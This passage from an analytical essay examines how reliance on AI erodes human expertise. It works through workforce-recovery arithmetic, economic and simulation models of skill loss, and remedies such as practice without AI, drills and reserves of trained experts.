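The early evidence fits the argument but doesn't establish it. Lovett cites an American payroll study by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. In the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 16 percent relative to other workers between October 2022 and September 2025, while employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by more than 8 percent. In August 2026, the same researchers put the gap for young workers at 19 percent but found no widespread displacement. Lovett acknowledges that most professions show no measurable change in hiring, that a Danish study found no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and that a profession-wide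 loss of expertise has been predicted but not observed.

Lovett considers software engineering, financial analysis and legal research more vulnerable than medicine, where regulators require supervised practice. The argument also lacks detail on how firms would respond to a shortage. If experienced lawyers became scarce, their pay would rise, and some firms would start training again. But those trainees would need years to become useful, and there might be few experienced lawyers left to teach them.

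### A profession that stops hiring

A hypothetical profession shows how much the timing matters. It has 100,000 experts with 25-year careers and evenly spread ages, so 4,000 retire every year. AI takes over the work and nobody new joins, but later the profession needs people again. Training takes five years, and each expert who stays for all five years trains one person.

If training restarts after 10 years, 60,000 experts are left. Over the next five years, 20,000 of them retire and the other 40,000 train 40,000 newcomers, for a total of 80,000 experts. Over the following five years, another 20,000 of the original experts retire. The remaining 20,000 and the 40,000 newcomers train 60,000 more, for a total of 120,000.

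If training restarts after 15 years, only 40,000 experts are left. Half retire during the first course, and the other half train 20,000 people. The rest of the original experts retire during the second course, so its graduates only replace them. The number of experts starts to grow with the third course.

| Years without newcomers | Experts left at restart | 5 years later | 10 years later | 15 years later | 20 years later |
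|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 | (enough already) | (enough already) |
| 15 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 80,000 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The profession is back above 100,000 within 20 years of newcomers ceasing to join in the first case, and within 35 years in the second. Waiting five years longer therefore delays full recovery by about 15 years. After 20 years without newcomers, 20,000 experts remain, but all of them will retire before they can finish training anyone, so a government that counted only the experts might overestimate how long it has to act.

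Larger classes help a great deal while there are still experts to teach them. If each expert trains four people instead of one, restarting training after 15 years produces 80,000 newcomers, who join the 20,000 remaining experts to bring the profession back to 100,000 within five years. But after 20 years, larger classes make no difference because no teacher stays to the end of the course.

In that case, a shorter course does help. If AI teaching cuts training from five years to three, the 8,000 experts with more than three years left can each train a successor. The profession has 16,000 members after three years and the same number after six. It then doubles every three years, passing 100,000 in the fifteenth year. If each member trains three people instead of one in each three-year course, the profession has 96,000 members after only six years. The 20,000 experts could also agree to put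 off retirement for five years. An AI system that could teach the whole course alone would remove the limit, but only if it was available and someone could tell whether its graduates were competent.

Even a few newcomers each year would prevent the worst case. If 400 newly qualified people, a tenth of the usual number, had joined each year, 8,000 of them would be working after 20 years, with most of their careers ahead of them. If each trained four people, the profession would have 40,000 experts five years later and could pass 100,000 within ten.

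These figures are probably too optimistic about the teachers, because they depend on the older experts staying competent while AI does their work. Some would need a refresher course before they could teach, and others might have found different jobs.

### How much skill a company would pay for

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, model a company that has to decide how much to involve a worker in a task that AI usually does better. The worker's skill, s, and the AI's capability, α, are both the share of a standard workload that each would complete correctly alone. The AI fails with probability π, which includes cases it can't handle as well as outages. The company chooses the worker's engagement, h, from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1 (the worker is fully involved). While the AI works,

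output = α + δ × h × (s − α)

where δ measures how strongly the worker's involvement affects the result. If the AI is better than the worker, s − α is negative, so involving the worker reduces output. When the AI fails, the worker takes over and output is simply s.

Engagement pays off later through its effect on skill:

change in skill = (1 − π) × [h × (φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

In this model, γ is how quickly people lose skill when they leave the work to AI, and φ is how quickly they learn by staying involved. The model has two periods. In the second, the company has no later period to prepare for, so it leaves all the work to the AI unless the AI fails.

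Capability and reliability have different effects because, in the second period, the worker's skill matters only when the AI fails. If the AI becomes more capable, the company earns more when the AI works, but the value of a skilled worker when it fails doesn't change. If the AI becomes more reliable, the company needs the worker less often and has less reason to pay for the skill.

One of the paper's own sets of numbers shows how this works. The AI's capability is 0.5 now and 0.6 later, and its chance of failure is 45 percent now and 35 percent later. The other values are φ = 0.5, γ = 0.3 and δ = 0.05. A full workload earns 3.65, the company values next period's money at 95 percent of today's, and a worker with skill s earns a wage of s^1.2. For a worker whose skill is 0.25, the calculation goes like this:

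1. The company wants to raise skill until the extra wage equals the extra benefit: 1.2 × s^0.2 = 3.65 × 0.35 − (3.65 × 0.05) / (0.95 × 0.525) ≈ 0.91. This gives a target skill of about 0.253.
2. With no engagement, the worker's skill would fall to 0.209. With full engagement, it would rise to 0.281.
3. The company reaches its target by setting engagement at about 61 percent. This lowers output while the AI works by about 1.5 percent.

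If the AI's later capability were 0.9 instead of 0.6, the answer would still be 61 percent. But if its later chance of failure were 30 percent instead of 35, the target would drop to 0.08, and the company would not engage this worker at all. With these numbers, the company pays nothing for anyone's skill as a fallback once that chance is below about 10 percent.

More reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because workers get less practice at taking over. The engagement needed to keep skill steady is γ / (φπ + γ). This works out to 57 percent when the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 92 percent when it fails 5 percent of the time.

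A company may also keep too little skill because workers can take it with them when they leave. When Singh and colleagues add a second company to their model, and workers care only slightly about what a job teaches them, engagement falls below the level a single company would choose. If workers care a lot, engagement can instead rise above that level, because companies may offer more practice to attract good people. A more capable AI encourages this because workers have more to learn from it. But competing companies give the practice mainly to workers who are already fairly skilled, whereas a single company concentrates on the least skilled.

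The model also leaves out harm to anyone else. If an AI failure costs a hospital $1 million in fees and its patients $9 million in harm, a hospital that counts only its own losses would spend at most a tenth of what the skill is worth to everyone. The model makes the doubtful assumption that workers who are at least as good as the AI keep their skill without practice, so it is a better guide to average workers than to the people an organisation would most want in an emergency.

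### A simulated collapse

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulate what happens to a whole population's skill as AI improves. In their model, people hand over more work as AI becomes better than they are and as others do the same. Skill, H, then changes according to

dH/dt = a × (H + 0.01) × (1 − H) × (1 − D) − b × H × D

where D is the share of work people hand over, a is the speed of learning and b the speed of forgetting. The term H + 0.01 means that people with hardly any skill learn very slowly.

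In the simulation, human skill collapses abruptly as AI capability rises. When AI capability is below 0.80, where 1 is perfect, human skill stays above 0.80. It drops to 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. With other settings, the steepest fall comes at an AI capability anywhere between 0.82 and 0.92.

In the simulation, people keep more skill when they sometimes work without AI. Periodic AI failures raise skill 2.7-fold because they force people to do the work themselves. Requiring people to do 20 percent of tasks without AI preserves 92 percent more skill than the baseline, which already includes a few AI failures. But if the baseline is low, people may still have little skill. At an AI capability of 0.90, for example, a 92 percent increase would raise skill only from 0.16 to 0.31.

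Park and colleagues also describe the loss as nearly irreversible, with a recovery time of around 100/a. That is much too pessimistic for a population that stops using AI (D = 0). Learning starts at that slow pace but speeds up as people gain skill, so skill rises from zero to one half in their equation in about 4.6/a. In the model, recovery fails mainly when people keep handing their work to AI.

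The evidence behind the simulation is thin. Park and colleagues fitted the speed of forgetting separately to single results from education, medicine, navigation and aviation, including the fall in the Polish colonoscopy study, which may have had other causes. With one free number for each result, the model could hardly fail to fit. They also matched it to school mathematics scores in 15 countries, but they used internet adoption to measure how much people delegated, and many other things affect school results. By their measure, GPT-4 reached the threshold in March 2023. Nobody has observed the sudden drop in skill that the model predicts, but this doesn't refute it, because skill would take time to fall.

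### Practice without AI

The most direct way to keep a skill is to keep using it. Singh and colleagues list several methods organisations have tried or proposed, such as requiring trainees to handle a minimum number of cases before getting access to AI. The oil company Shell requires new employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI. Lovett suggests that professional bodies could occasionally test members without AI and offer a separate credential to those who can work unaided.

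If an employer requires some work to be done without AI, the loss of output depends heavily on whether the rule sets a share of time or a share of tasks. Suppose AI makes a programmer ten times faster. If the programmer spends 20 percent of working time without AI, output is 18 percent lower than it would be with AI all the time. If the programmer does 20 percent of tasks without AI, those tasks take up most of the week and output is 64 percent lower. Few companies would accept a loss that large, so a rule based on time is more realistic than the task-based rule in Park and colleagues' simulation.

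A little practice may be enough if it is frequent. If people lose half of their gains in accuracy in 6.5 months, those who practice every three months would lose roughly a quarter before the next exercise. Liu and colleagues recommend giving less experienced workers occasional tasks without AI, partly to find out whether AI is teaching them or hiding a loss of skill.

### Drills and reserves

Drills test the whole organisation as well as its members' skills. Britain's maritime safety agency advised ships in October 2026 to plan for losing satellite navigation and to practise the alternatives, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for life without GPS* (2026). Liu and colleagues recommend drills in which the AI tool is unavailable and others in which it gives poor results. They also warn that a team can seem well prepared when it sends every difficult case to the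 same specialist. An employer could check for this by running the drill while that person is on holiday.

A drill once or twice a year probably can't maintain a complex skill. An accountant who audits by hand for two days a year may remember the procedure but will meet few unusual cases. Drills are better at revealing a loss of skill than at preventing one, which is useful if the organisation can then arrange more practice.

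The alternative is to keep a few people in full practice. With 25-year careers, a reserve of 5,000 experts needs 200 new members a year. Since training takes five years, about 1,000 people would be in training at any time. A large profession could support that, but 5,000 people can't do the work of 100,000. They could check AI's work, handle the most urgent cases and teach. If each expert, including the newly trained, taught four people every five years, the profession could grow to 25,000 in five years and 125,000 in ten.

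Such a reserve needs real work to do. Carraway's foundation had no way to replace its members when they died, and an employer that never uses its experts will be tempted to cut them.

Military reserves show how easily former practitioners can remain on call without staying trained. The US Army called up about 20,000 members of the Individual Ready Reserve for the 1991 Gulf War, so the system can work. But GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990) found that most of the reservists had received no mobilisation training in 1987 or 1988, and that the training given often did not match their wartime jobs. According to Task & Purpose, the Army and Marine Corps recalled roughly 18,000 people between 2003 and 2006, and a full exercise to test the reserve would be the first since the 1970s.

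### Skills that may not be worth keeping

Losing a skill usually does no harm. Engineers no longer use slide rules, and few people would pay to train a reserve of slide-rule experts, because a spare calculator is a cheaper fallback. Tsim and colleagues likewise think medical trainees can leave some tasks entirely to AI, but need a human teacher for others, either because the tasks involve ethical judgement or because trainees would lose too much by not learning them. Learning to do by hand what AI does reliably also takes time that a medical student could spend examining patients.

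The Navy gave most students at the Naval Academy three hours of theory in celestial navigation, and gave far more training to the officers who would navigate its ships. Those officers could still use GPS.

A skill that looks useless can still be a step towards one that matters. Reading thousands of routine contracts may have little value once AI reads them faster, but it may also be how lawyers learn to recognise a strange clause. Similarly, the Navy's instructors say that students who start with manual methods, such as using a sextant, understand the electronic systems better and are readier to question what a screen shows. The instructors have not published a comparison with officers who trained only on screens. If a shorter exercise taught lawyers to spot strange clauses just as well, they could stop reading the routine contracts without losing anything important.
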